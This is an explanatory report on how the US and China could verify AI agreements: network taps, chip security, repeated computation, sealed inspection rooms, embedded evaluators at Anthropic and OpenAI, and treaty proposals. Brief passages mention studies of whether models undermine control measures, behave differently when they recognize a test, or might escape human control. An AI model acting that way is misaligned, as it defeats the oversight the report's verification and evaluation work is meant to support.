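A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. In the versions designed for AI agreements, the tap calculates a fingerprint, or *hash*, of the data, and inspectors do not receive the copy itself. The hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can work back from it to the contents. The host keeps the original data. If inspectors later ask to have a piece of it checked, that piece has to match the hash recorded at the time.

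The value of a network tap depends on where it is. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) distinguishes three main places to put one. The cables between a data center and the outside world carry instructions, users' questions and the model's answers. The cables to the storage machines carry training data and saved copies of models. The cables between chips carry intermediate results, which mean little on their own, but a tap there could expose any job that needs many chips to work together.

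Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of the site would cost less than 0.01% of the data center's price. Taps on the internal cables would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%, even if they recorded only random samples of the traffic. For a $32 billion site like OpenAI's in Abilene, that is less than about $3 million for the edge and roughly $64 million to $480 million for the internal cables. Many of the shortest internal cables are copper, which is much harder to tap than optical fiber. Cankaya expects equipment for tapping copper to take at least a year to reach production.

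Stock exchanges already use taps to time and record their traffic, but AI data centers carry far more data. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports tests in which an engineering firm that works on verification equipment tried to calculate fingerprints of the data on a link carrying 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second. A server with 32 processor cores kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more, using either of two fast methods. No method kept up when packets were 512 bytes or smaller. The result is encouraging because AI data centers often use large packets. But the newest links are two to four times as fast, and a separate server for every link would take up a lot of room. A more compact network processor reached only about 162 gigabits a second.

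Both sides must also be able to trust the tap, which sits in the host's building and handles the host's traffic. The inspecting party must be sure that it records everything, and the host must be sure that only fingerprints leave it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* proposes a gateway, which nobody has built yet, in which processors from both sides check each other's results so that neither side has to rely on the other's processors. The fingerprints would be evidence of what passed through the cable, but inspectors would need another method to decide whether the work was allowed.

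### Limits on links between chips

Limits on the links between groups of chips, which could be used as early as stage 4, are meant to prevent a large training run rather than detect one. If several groups were training a model with a trillion weights and had to exchange two bytes per weight, each exchange would total two terabytes. Over a connection limited to one gigabit a second, that would take more than four hours, and training normally needs a great many exchanges. The text from a group answering customers at 100,000 words a second would use less than 1% of the same connection.

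*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers such limits one of the more promising ways to rule out large runs and expects them to need only minor changes to existing technology. The host reveals almost nothing, but the inspecting party has to trust that the equipment enforces the limit.

### Security features in the chips

The chip itself is the most direct source of evidence. It could check that it had started with approved software, keep a protected log of its work, and sign the log with a secret key. Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. If the chips were secure enough, it would also require no sensors or extra cables.

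Both sides would have to trust the manufacturer, which is difficult if the chips are American and the inspectors Chinese. They would also have to trust a design that outsiders can examine only in part. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes an attempt to work out how Nvidia's version of confidential computing protects data on its chips. Public information was incomplete, so the researchers pieced together what they could, experimented on the one open-source component, and had to guess at how some of the rest works. They reported several security findings to Nvidia.

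New chips could have better protection, but states would have to wait for them or replace the ones they own. An alternative is to place a separate secure processor next to each existing chip, inside an enclosure that shows or resists tampering. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. Cankaya's 2026 working paper on verification still lists an enclosure that factories could quickly mass-produce as an open research problem.

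### Repeating a sample of the work

Inspectors can also check a declared calculation by repeating it. The host records the inputs, model and outputs of each job. The inspectors pick jobs at random, a computer reruns them, and the results should match the records. If they do, the inspectors have good evidence about the declared work as a whole, by the same sampling arithmetic used for counting chips.

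A repeated calculation may not give exactly the same answer, because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can produce a slightly different total, and an AI chip performs many such additions at once. Inspectors who require an exact match may therefore accuse an honest host, but tolerating small differences gives a dishonest host some room to hide things. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that for inference the host can solve this by recording a few details, such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip processed together. He reproduced the rounding exactly for a model with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

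The computation must be repeated somewhere that neither side can use to steal from or deceive the other. The host has to bring in its model and its customers' data, and the inspecting party has to be able to trust the computer that checks them. Scher and Thiergart call a facility that both sides trust "a tall order".

Repeating declared jobs also does not show whether the chips did something else in between. As an extra check, the inspecting party can have the host overwrite the machines' memory with unpredictable numbers. It then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. If the host answers correctly in that time, almost no memory was left for a hidden model or program.

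Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* tested parts of this procedure on a server with H200 chips. From the measured speeds, the firm estimated that wiping one tray of a newer Nvidia system, the GB200, excluding its disks, would take 43 minutes. Including the disks could take more than 24 hours, because the test disk slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed once it was little more than 1% full. If done weekly, a 43-minute wipe would use less than half a percent of the chips' time, and a 24-hour wipe would use 14%. The firm suggests studying data centers that keep the disks apart from the chips. It has not yet worked out how to wipe the memory in network switches.

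### Cankaya's sealed room

A working paper by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute combines taps and repeated calculations in one design. The paper is a draft, and he asks experts to find mistakes in it. He assumes that the host and the inspecting party are hostile states with the best hackers in the world, and that neither will ever trust a complex chip made by the other. He points out that nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Both sides can more easily trust an optical splitter, which joins two glass fibers so that light from one cable continues along two. An inspector with a microscope can confirm that it does nothing else.

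Suppose a customer sends a question to a model in a Chinese data center that American inspectors are monitoring. The question and the answer pass through an American tap on the cable connecting a group of servers to the rest of the network. The tap calculates fingerprints of the traffic without interpreting its contents. The fingerprints leave through a splitter, so the Chinese operator sees exactly what the Americans receive and can recalculate every fingerprint from its own copy of the data. The operator also passes the signal through its own equipment, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the light itself. Another splitter lets the Americans confirm that the operator has not changed the fingerprints.

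Weeks later, the Americans choose some fingerprints at random and send a request over a one-way link. The operator must put the matching data into a sealed room inside the data center, along with anything else needed to repeat the calculation. The room has at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Each system checks that the data match the fingerprints, repeats the calculation, and checks whether the agreement allowed it. The systems compare their findings, and a result leaves the room only if the findings match. If all is well, the result may contain only the fingerprints the Americans asked about.

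The operator cannot rewrite its records after learning which ones the Americans have chosen, because the Americans already hold the fingerprints. It can refuse to supply the data, but that counts as a failed check. The model, the question and the answer never leave the site, not even in encrypted form. Arms-control laboratories have built simpler devices on the same principle. One, CIVET, analyzes radiation from a nuclear warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

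This greatly reduces the risk that better tools could later exploit the records. The inspecting party can run new software on old data, but only inside the room, and it still takes home only a short verdict. However, the host must store a large amount of data, or be able to reproduce it, for as long as the agreement requires.

The sealed room is also the most dangerous part of the design, because it contains a foreign government's computers and the host feeds them its model weights and its customers' data. Cankaya says that a leak of even a few bits from the room could matter. A computer could leak one bit by deliberately producing a wrong result, which would block the verdict, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults would trigger an investigation. The room might be as small as three racks, which makes it easier to guard than a whole data center. But each monitored site would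 need its own room unless the host was willing to move secret data between sites.

An honest host will also fail a check sometimes. If the room repeats 3,000 jobs a day and a technical fault spoils one in 10,000, a false discrepancy will appear about every three days. The states would need a procedure for telling faults from cheating without requiring the host to reveal more each time. Cankaya says the design needs one but leaves the political details to others.

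Deciding what counts as a violation is also difficult. It is easy to check that an answer came from an approved model, but much harder to decide whether a conversation about chemistry helped someone build a weapon. Cankaya suggests that AI systems inside the room could make such judgments, but they would have to resist attempts to mislead them, and both governments would have to accept their conclusions.

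The inspector might eventually not need the room. A host could use a *zero-knowledge proof* to prove mathematically that it had performed a calculation correctly, without revealing the data. Cankaya cites a demonstration in which a single older chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 2,048-token text (tokens are words or parts of words) through a model with 13 billion parameters. This is far too slow for checking every answer, but perhaps not for checking a small random sample.

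### Why inference is easier to check than training

Inference consists of small, separate tasks. A group of a few hundred chips can answer a question on its own, so the taps can monitor only the traffic entering and leaving the group, and not the enormous traffic inside it. A computer in the sealed room can recompute one answer without recomputing the thousands before it.

A large training run is a single calculation spread over the whole site. Each step depends on the one before, and little data leaves the building until the operator saves a copy of the model. Inspectors would have to either place taps around the entire cluster, which would give them few outputs to check, or tap the very fast cables between the chips. They would also need much more computing power to repeat the work. If one training step takes 100,000 chips ten seconds, a rack of 72 chips would need almost four hours to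 repeat it, even with enough memory and the same efficiency per chip, and a long run contains many thousands of steps.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that no technical method for verifying training exists, so rules based on training compute still rely on what developers report. In the discussion *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* on the forum LessWrong, one participant suggests starting with inference and examining finished models until methods for verifying training are ready.

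The design could still help enforce a ban on training at sites that are supposed to do only inference. The operator would have to explain all traffic leaving its servers by pointing to declared requests, and it could not explain training traffic this way. States could then allow training at a few sites under closer supervision and use Cankaya's method at the rest. This would work only if the host could not get useful results past the taps. Cankaya expects that engineers could reduce any hidden channel to a very low speed but not eliminate it.

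Much of the complexity also comes from Cankaya's aim that inspectors should be able to identify every calculation. He argues that the total number of operations, or the share of time spent on training, is not enough to show whether a state is secretly developing or using AI. He also asks readers whether his aim is too ambitious. If two governments wanted only to prevent large training runs, current sensors and limits on links would be simpler and would expose less. But the governments would have to start again with new equipment if they later agreed on rules about which models companies may use.

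### Interviews and whistleblowers

Governments could start gathering information from staff long before the monitoring equipment is ready. Inspectors could interview engineers separately about what the chips had been used for, then compare their accounts with one another and with the declared jobs. A whistleblower program would let staff report violations safely and confidentially. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists legal protection for whistleblowers as one of four routes to verification, along with audits, software and hardware.

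These methods have precedents and reveal things that no sensor can, such as why a company ran a job or whether another site exists. Scher and Thiergart think they are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, since the result depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they can lie. If each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 64% with 50 people and 18% with ten. A company that automated more of its engineering would have to trust fewer people with the secret.

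The figures could be much lower where the government itself is breaking the agreement, because an engineer who reported the violation might face a charge of treason. A foreign power could offer protection abroad, but the host government might then see the program as a way to recruit spies. Baker and colleagues suggest that whistleblowers report privately and only on narrow, agreed subjects. Interviews would need similar limits, since an engineer who can describe a banned training run could also reveal details of legal ones. Better lie detectors might help inspectors, though governments could easily abuse them.

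### The trials at Amodo and Lucid

Most measurements so far come from tests of individual parts of a future system. Amodo Design hosted the H200 chips on which Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson measured current, and it tested fingerprints and memory wipes separately. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes plans for two trials that would be more complete.

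Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of H200 chips. The pilot will combine network taps with DiFR, a method for checking repeated inference when rounding makes the results differ slightly. It should help show whether the fingerprints from a working rack contain enough information for someone to repeat the declared job, which the separate tests cannot show.

The other trial is at Lucid Computing, a startup that is installing instruments on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring, has technical authority over the test plan, and publishes the results, including failures. This matters because the people who invent a detector usually also choose the disguises they test it against. The announcement gave no results from either trial.

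Lucid Computing also offers researchers free access to a site in a commercial data center in Sunnyvale, California, if they promise to publish what they find. According to its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, the site has one cabinet and room for more, but AI chips are "not guaranteed". Without chips, researchers could still learn a lot about where to put sensors, how to reach the cables and when technicians can work on them, but they could not test whether inspectors would notice a hidden training run.

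Amodo cites as a model the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each government saw the other's instruments at work on its own test site. One company's trial, even with a determined red team, cannot show whether a government would accept a rival's computers next to its own models.

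## Access that exists in 2026 and proposals for the next steps

As of early December 2026, no government has reported inspecting a rival's AI data center. But since October, two American AI companies have agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices, and since August, the European Commission has been able to examine AI models under EU law. The United States and China have agreed to resume talks about AI, though the main proposal their officials have publicly described is about warnings of incidents, not inspections.

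### METR's team at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so the company shows it to outsiders, who publish their conclusions about the risks.

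According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But bank examiners work for the government and banks cannot turn them away, while METR's team is there under a contract.

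Anthropic still withholds customer data, privileged communications with lawyers, and the architecture of its models from the six people at METR who have internal access (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). The company said it withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with other developers and could leak the design by accident. The six also have to work separately from the rest of METR.

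Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in categories the two defined beforehand, and Anthropic decides what belongs in them. METR can tell readers what access it had. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights, and those on the lowest of its three tiers see only what the company selects and need its approval to publish.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a November assessment for which METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and the computing power used for training. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised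 by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Its redaction rights in this case covered anything non-public, which is broader than the categories it described in October. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot check the reasoning. Cotra (2026) had warned in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment.

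METR has been able to disagree publicly with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The program the company announced on November 16 is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors.

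Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the measures meant to control them. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

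*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication rules. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

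Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff and can decline requests for access beyond the original agreement, but Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce takes no payment. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. The complete report goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

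The rule about internal models would be the most serious limitation for a foreign government that wanted to use the findings. Such a government would worry at least as much about models a rival had kept to itself as about those already on sale.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the program and praised the choice of assessors, but thought the program clearly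 fell short of Altman's promise.

### Regulators and promised auditors

Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model without the developer's invitation, if necessary with access to the source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and cover models and documents but not buildings.

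In the United States, government evaluators depend on AI companies' cooperation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluate their advanced models. The National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment since April 2024 to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. A June 2026 executive order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing their most capable models.

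Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3 that six of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. OpenAI says its four assessors are part of how it is fulfilling this pledge, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If he is right, a company can satisfy the accord without giving anyone physical access to its chips.

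| Who has access | What they can examine | Who sets the limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, internal systems, records and staff | Anthropic, by contract |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Selected models, training records and safety tests; some can talk to staff | OpenAI, by contract |
| European Commission | Models, source code and documents | EU law |
| CAISI and the National Nuclear Security Administration | Models | Voluntary agreements with companies |
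| Auditors under the White House accord | Differs by company | The companies, under a voluntary accord |

None of these arrangements allows foreign inspectors to enter a data center, count its chips or attach instruments to them. METR's review of Anthropic's training data comes closest, because it covered how much computing power the company used. But METR reviewed the company's own figures, which an inspecting government would want to check against the machines.

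### What a rival government could learn from this

The Chinese government would have little reason to accept METR's word about Anthropic. Anthropic chose METR as its evaluator, and the US government could break an agreement at a site METR never visits. Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University, writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that Beijing cannot separate evaluations of American companies' closed models from those companies' interests, and that Washington finds little reassurance in a safety pledge that no outsider has checked.

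A company willing to admit METR would not necessarily admit Chinese inspectors. Anthropic can enforce its contract with METR in court, but it would have no such recourse against an inspector who took secrets home to Beijing. Even with that protection, Anthropic withheld its models' architecture from METR and removed evidence that might help competitors. A company takes less risk in admitting inspectors from its own government, which can prosecute officials who leak and usually wants the company to stay ahead of foreign rivals.

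But a foreign inspector might need much less access than METR has. Counting chips doesn't require access to training records, source code or the company's staff, so a government could reasonably refuse to give foreign evaluators METR's level of access and still accept foreign chip counters. The American pilots are therefore weak evidence of which of the five stages a rival state could reach.

Some of the evaluators' procedures could be useful in an international agreement, including their right to say publicly that the host withheld something and how this affected their conclusions. Apollo's rule about conversations with staff might also suit inspectors who interview engineers, because it would let them follow up on what they hear without immediately publishing it.

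### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Asia Society calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. The Asia Society blames this mainly on the talks being run by diplomats and White House staff, without the agencies that knew how to test models.

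The summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026 led to a new dialogue. China announced it as a formal result, but the United States at first issued no matching statement. The Asia Society thinks bureaucracy may delay the talks before mistrust does. In the United States, CAISI knows the most about testing models but cannot regulate them, and in April the White House pushed out its new director after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In China, several ministries and security agencies share responsibility, and none is clearly in charge of evaluating the most advanced models.

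This problem would be harder in an agreement on data centers than it was for the Stockholm negotiators, who could rely on defense ministries to open their own bases. An agency that can test models cannot promise foreign inspectors entry to a private building, and officials who can arrange entry may not know what the inspectors need to see.

The next public step came on September 20, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent described this as a communication channel rather than a treaty. The Chinese account of the meeting listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the proposal. As of September 21, Beijing had not said whether it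 accepted, and the two sides had agreed to meet again about AI but had not set a date.

Such alerts would resemble the hotlines and notices used in early confidence-building measures. A government would receive one only after an incident, and only if the other side noticed it and chose to report it. Neither government would have to disclose where its data centers were.

The American side kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although China has consistently wanted to reopen the issue. Leaving it out may not matter for incident alerts, but it would make exchanging lists of chips awkward. A complete Chinese list would show how many restricted American chips had reached China and might help Washington find out how they got there. Chinese negotiators would probably want concessions on export controls in return.

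In November, as the two governments moved ahead with a formal dialogue, Chinese and Western researchers published their joint study on verification, partly to support such talks.

### Proposals that begin without inspections

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he presents as modest and pragmatic. As the name suggests, each government would do much of the work at home. A rival could see some results without entering any buildings, but could not use them to check whether the other country was keeping to a limit on training.

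IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes that the two governments set up, in phases, a coordinating group with subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. After an incident, the two sides would consult and review what had happened. The proposal is modeled on an existing forum in which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea, so the governments would not have to invent every procedure.

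The nuclear policy specialist Ankit Panda and his coauthor James McKeon want verification experts from both countries to start meeting. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) argues that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, and advises AI researchers to prepare the technical work even when an agreement looks unlikely. The case for such meetings is that politics can change faster than engineers can build an instrument that both sides trust. The meetings would also reveal few secrets, since the experts could discuss methods without discussing particular sites.

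The Joint Verification Experiment supports only part of this plan, because both governments already wanted an answer. Experts who meet without government backing may produce a good design that nobody uses, but having a design when the politics change is still better than having none.

### Proposals that build up monitoring

Baker recommends that states set up an incomplete verification system early, with legal powers and precedents that would let them close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. They would also develop ways to check hardware without exposing the host's secrets. A first agreement might, for example, allow two visits a year but already contain the rules for 20, much as the Open Skies Treaty phased in its quotas and sensors.

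It is difficult to get governments to agree to the stronger powers at the start, but progress can be slow when they leave those powers for later. Iraq's secret nuclear program came to light in 1991, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not adopt the Additional Protocol, its standard agreement for wider access, until 1997. Even then, each state could choose whether to accept it. The Vienna Document's inspection quota never rose. Baker's plan therefore depends heavily on what the first agreement permits.

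Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who counted compliance mechanisms in earlier treaties, would put continuous monitoring first. They propose a new treaty organization with a global network that collects power-grid data, semiconductor export records, patterns of cloud use and data that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit a site if the network detected an anomaly or a member state requested a visit, and would routinely visit the most important facilities.

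This order differs less from the European one than it appears to, because most of the data would come from outside the data centers. The network would mainly improve the outside observation of stage 1 and help inspectors choose which sites to visit.

Unusual computing activity would also trigger some inspections automatically, so no government would have to accuse another, as it must when requesting a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But someone would have to set the threshold for an alarm. With a low threshold, inspectors would visit many innocent sites, which hosts would resent. If every member had to agree on the threshold, a state with something to hide could insist on a high one. Nobody yet knows how many false alarms real power data would produce.

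Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits, based on how far an audit's conclusions would hold up if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. Governments could use these levels to state how much assurance each stage of inspection provides. METR's conclusions about Anthropic depend largely on honest records and staff, which may be enough for a public that wants to know how a company manages risk. Two rival states enforcing a ban would need assurance near the top level, which is not yet feasible.

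### Proof instead of trust

Dong argues that cooperation need not wait until trust is rebuilt, contrary to common advice. She points out that Cold War arms control relied on satellites, seismic monitoring and inspections, so neither side had to depend on the other's good intentions. The European record only partly supports her, because Moscow did not accept on-site inspection until Gorbachev came to power.

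One proposal focuses more on models than on data center buildings. Before a model's release, third parties would test its most worrying abilities, such as writing attack code. After release, the system running the model would record which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, in a form that reveals any tampering. Cryptography could prove facts about those records to an outsider without revealing the model's weights or data.

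This appeals to a host because inspectors get the answer to their question without also seeing everything around it, as they usually would in an inspection. But such proofs are still slow for large models, and they cover only declared work, so governments would also need chip counts or power readings. Dong acknowledges that the benchmarks, tools and rules are at an early stage and that the two sides would still argue over where to draw red lines and who supplies the test data.

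Shih and colleagues first turn a general goal into a claim that someone could check, then discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Evaluators such as METR seem to fit the first, Dong's cryptography the second, and chip counts and network taps the third. The researchers say the existing methods vary in maturity, and they want the United States and China to develop methods that both can trust. The paper has both Chinese and Western authors, which shows at least that specialists from the two countries can discuss all three approaches together, but it does not commit either government to any of them.

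### A halt with intrusive verification

The draft treaty on artificial superintelligence mentioned near the beginning (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require the most at once. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop dangerous advances in AI but keep today's safe uses available. Members would limit the size of training runs and ban some kinds of research. To check compliance, they would track AI chips and verify what the chips were doing.

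The halt requires more verification than an exchange of information would. A missed site in an information exchange leaves a gap in what states know, but a state that secretly continues after everyone else has stopped could gain a lead that nobody would be working to match. Intrusive checks are therefore a condition for accepting the halt, and a gradual opening would have to finish before the limits took effect.

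A halt could also make inspections easier to accept, because a training method copied during an inspection is less useful to a government that is barred from training large models. The Soviet Union made a similar argument in 1959 for tying inspection to disarmament. The argument holds only if the halt lasts, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

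### How much time is left

The Asia Society expects the American and Chinese governments to need at least one or two years to build a lasting process. It would probably combine technical exchanges, political oversight and a few narrow confidence-building measures, starting with risks both sides already recognize, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Center for American Progress, writing before the September talks, argued that time was the scarcest resource for keeping AI under control. A commentary from Tsinghua University's CISS also urged both governments to move quickly.

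If Anthropic kept improving its models at the rate METR estimates, twice the earlier one, two years of talks would span about as much progress as four years did before. By comparison, European states took 11 years to get from voluntary notices at Helsinki to compulsory inspections at Stockholm.

People who think dangerous models are close disagree about whether to take small steps. Some would skip them because they would come too late. Others would take them because nothing larger could be ready in time, and because a working channel would be useful if an accident changed what governments were willing to accept. Baker's incomplete system makes sense mainly for the second group. It is a poor choice for someone who expects no such change, or who expects the accident to do irreversible damage.

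### Whether early cheating would be decisive

The IAEA tries to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material in time for other states to respond. For plutonium, that quantity is eight kilograms. The agency can tolerate small errors in its accounts because less than a significant quantity should not be enough for a bomb.

Nobody has agreed on a significant quantity for AI, and the proposals for the next steps rest on different guesses about it. A hidden site with 5,000 of the chips in the earlier examples would need 579 days for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but only 58 days for one of 10²⁵. An incomplete system with yearly visits could be adequate if the danger begins at 10²⁶, because inspectors who arrive in the second year may still be in time, but it could be nearly useless if the danger begins at 10²⁵.

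Scher and colleagues think an undetected violation could be catastrophic, so they want strong checks from the start. Panda and McKeon warn against planning only for the worst case. They note that American planners never quite stopped fearing a Soviet first strike, and that uncertainty about a rival encourages expensive precautions. Partial information could reduce those precautions even if it left some chance of cheating.

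Each position is reasonable for a different kind of agreement. Two states that want to avoid overestimating each other can tolerate a few missing chips, as NATO and the Warsaw Pact could tolerate a few missing tanks. States that have banned something they think could cause human extinction will accept much less uncertainty.

### Whether governments would admit foreign inspectors

An article in Lawfare objects to human inspectors because they notice and remember things they did not come to see. Both sides can examine software to confirm that it keeps and sends only what the task requires, but they cannot do the same with a person. The article cites a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organization.

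Those three organizations wanted the demonstration to work and had no reason to attack one another. Two hostile governments would also have to trust the chips that ran the software, which is the problem Cankaya's sealed room is meant to solve. The software could reduce the number of foreign visits and the secrets each one exposes, but someone would still have to inspect the building, because software inside a declared site cannot detect an unexplained power cable or a hall missing from the floor plan.

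Inspectors could also come from countries outside the AI race. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes that Australia develop verification methods, partly because it has no leading AI companies. Australian inspectors would have no domestic laboratory to favor and no advanced program that could use a rival's secrets. Australia also hosts 21 stations of the global network that monitors nuclear tests, and has 160 data centers where researchers could try out instruments.

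According to the article, Beijing would probably not see an American ally as neutral. Australian inspectors might share what they learned with Washington, as some members of the UN teams in Iraq did. A team drawn from allies of both sides and from countries close to neither might be easier to accept. However, more participants means more people who could leak information, so an international team does not remove that risk for the host.

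Staffing an inspectorate would also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The total cost would be manageable, since a hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, about 0.3% of the price of OpenAI's Abilene site. It would be harder to keep inspectors from leaving to work for the companies they had just inspected and taking knowledge of competitors with them. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include cooling-off periods, and an inspectorate would probably need long ones.

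### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Many of these proposals borrow from nuclear arms control, and some specialists think they borrow too freely. In his article with McKeon, Panda complains that AI researchers often mix two kinds of verification. The IAEA checks whether a country's civilian nuclear program is really civilian, while arms control lets states check one another's compliance with negotiated limits, as under the INF Treaty. Panda has also written with Chris LaRoche about the problems with comparing AI to nuclear weapons.

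The IAEA is a weak precedent for compulsory access to American and Chinese data centers, despite the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI". Its compulsory inspections apply mainly to countries that have given up nuclear weapons. The five recognized nuclear powers, including the United States and China, decide for themselves which civilian sites to offer for inspection. The treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent.

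The Asia Society doubts that an arms-control framework would suit the testing and release of AI models, because so much commerce depends on them. Private companies developed the technology, which spreads through commercial products, so they will have more to lose from any limit. Governments have also had no single shock comparable to the first nuclear explosion in 1945, so they may be slower to agree on what the danger is.

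Andersson Sundén and colleagues support learning from treaties but see similar problems. A chemical inspector can check for a banned substance, but an AI inspector may have to judge whether an ability is dangerous, when the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. AI also changes every 6 to 24 months, while the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely hold. Dong adds that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, so a single certificate would not be enough. Cotra thinks the discussion of audits has advanced further than the science, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control.

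These objections are strongest against agreements about what models can do. A chip does not behave differently during an inspection, and inspectors can count chips without deciding what makes a model dangerous. The nuclear comparison is therefore more useful for limits on hardware, although the number of chips a dangerous model requires may change much faster than the amount of plutonium a bomb requires.
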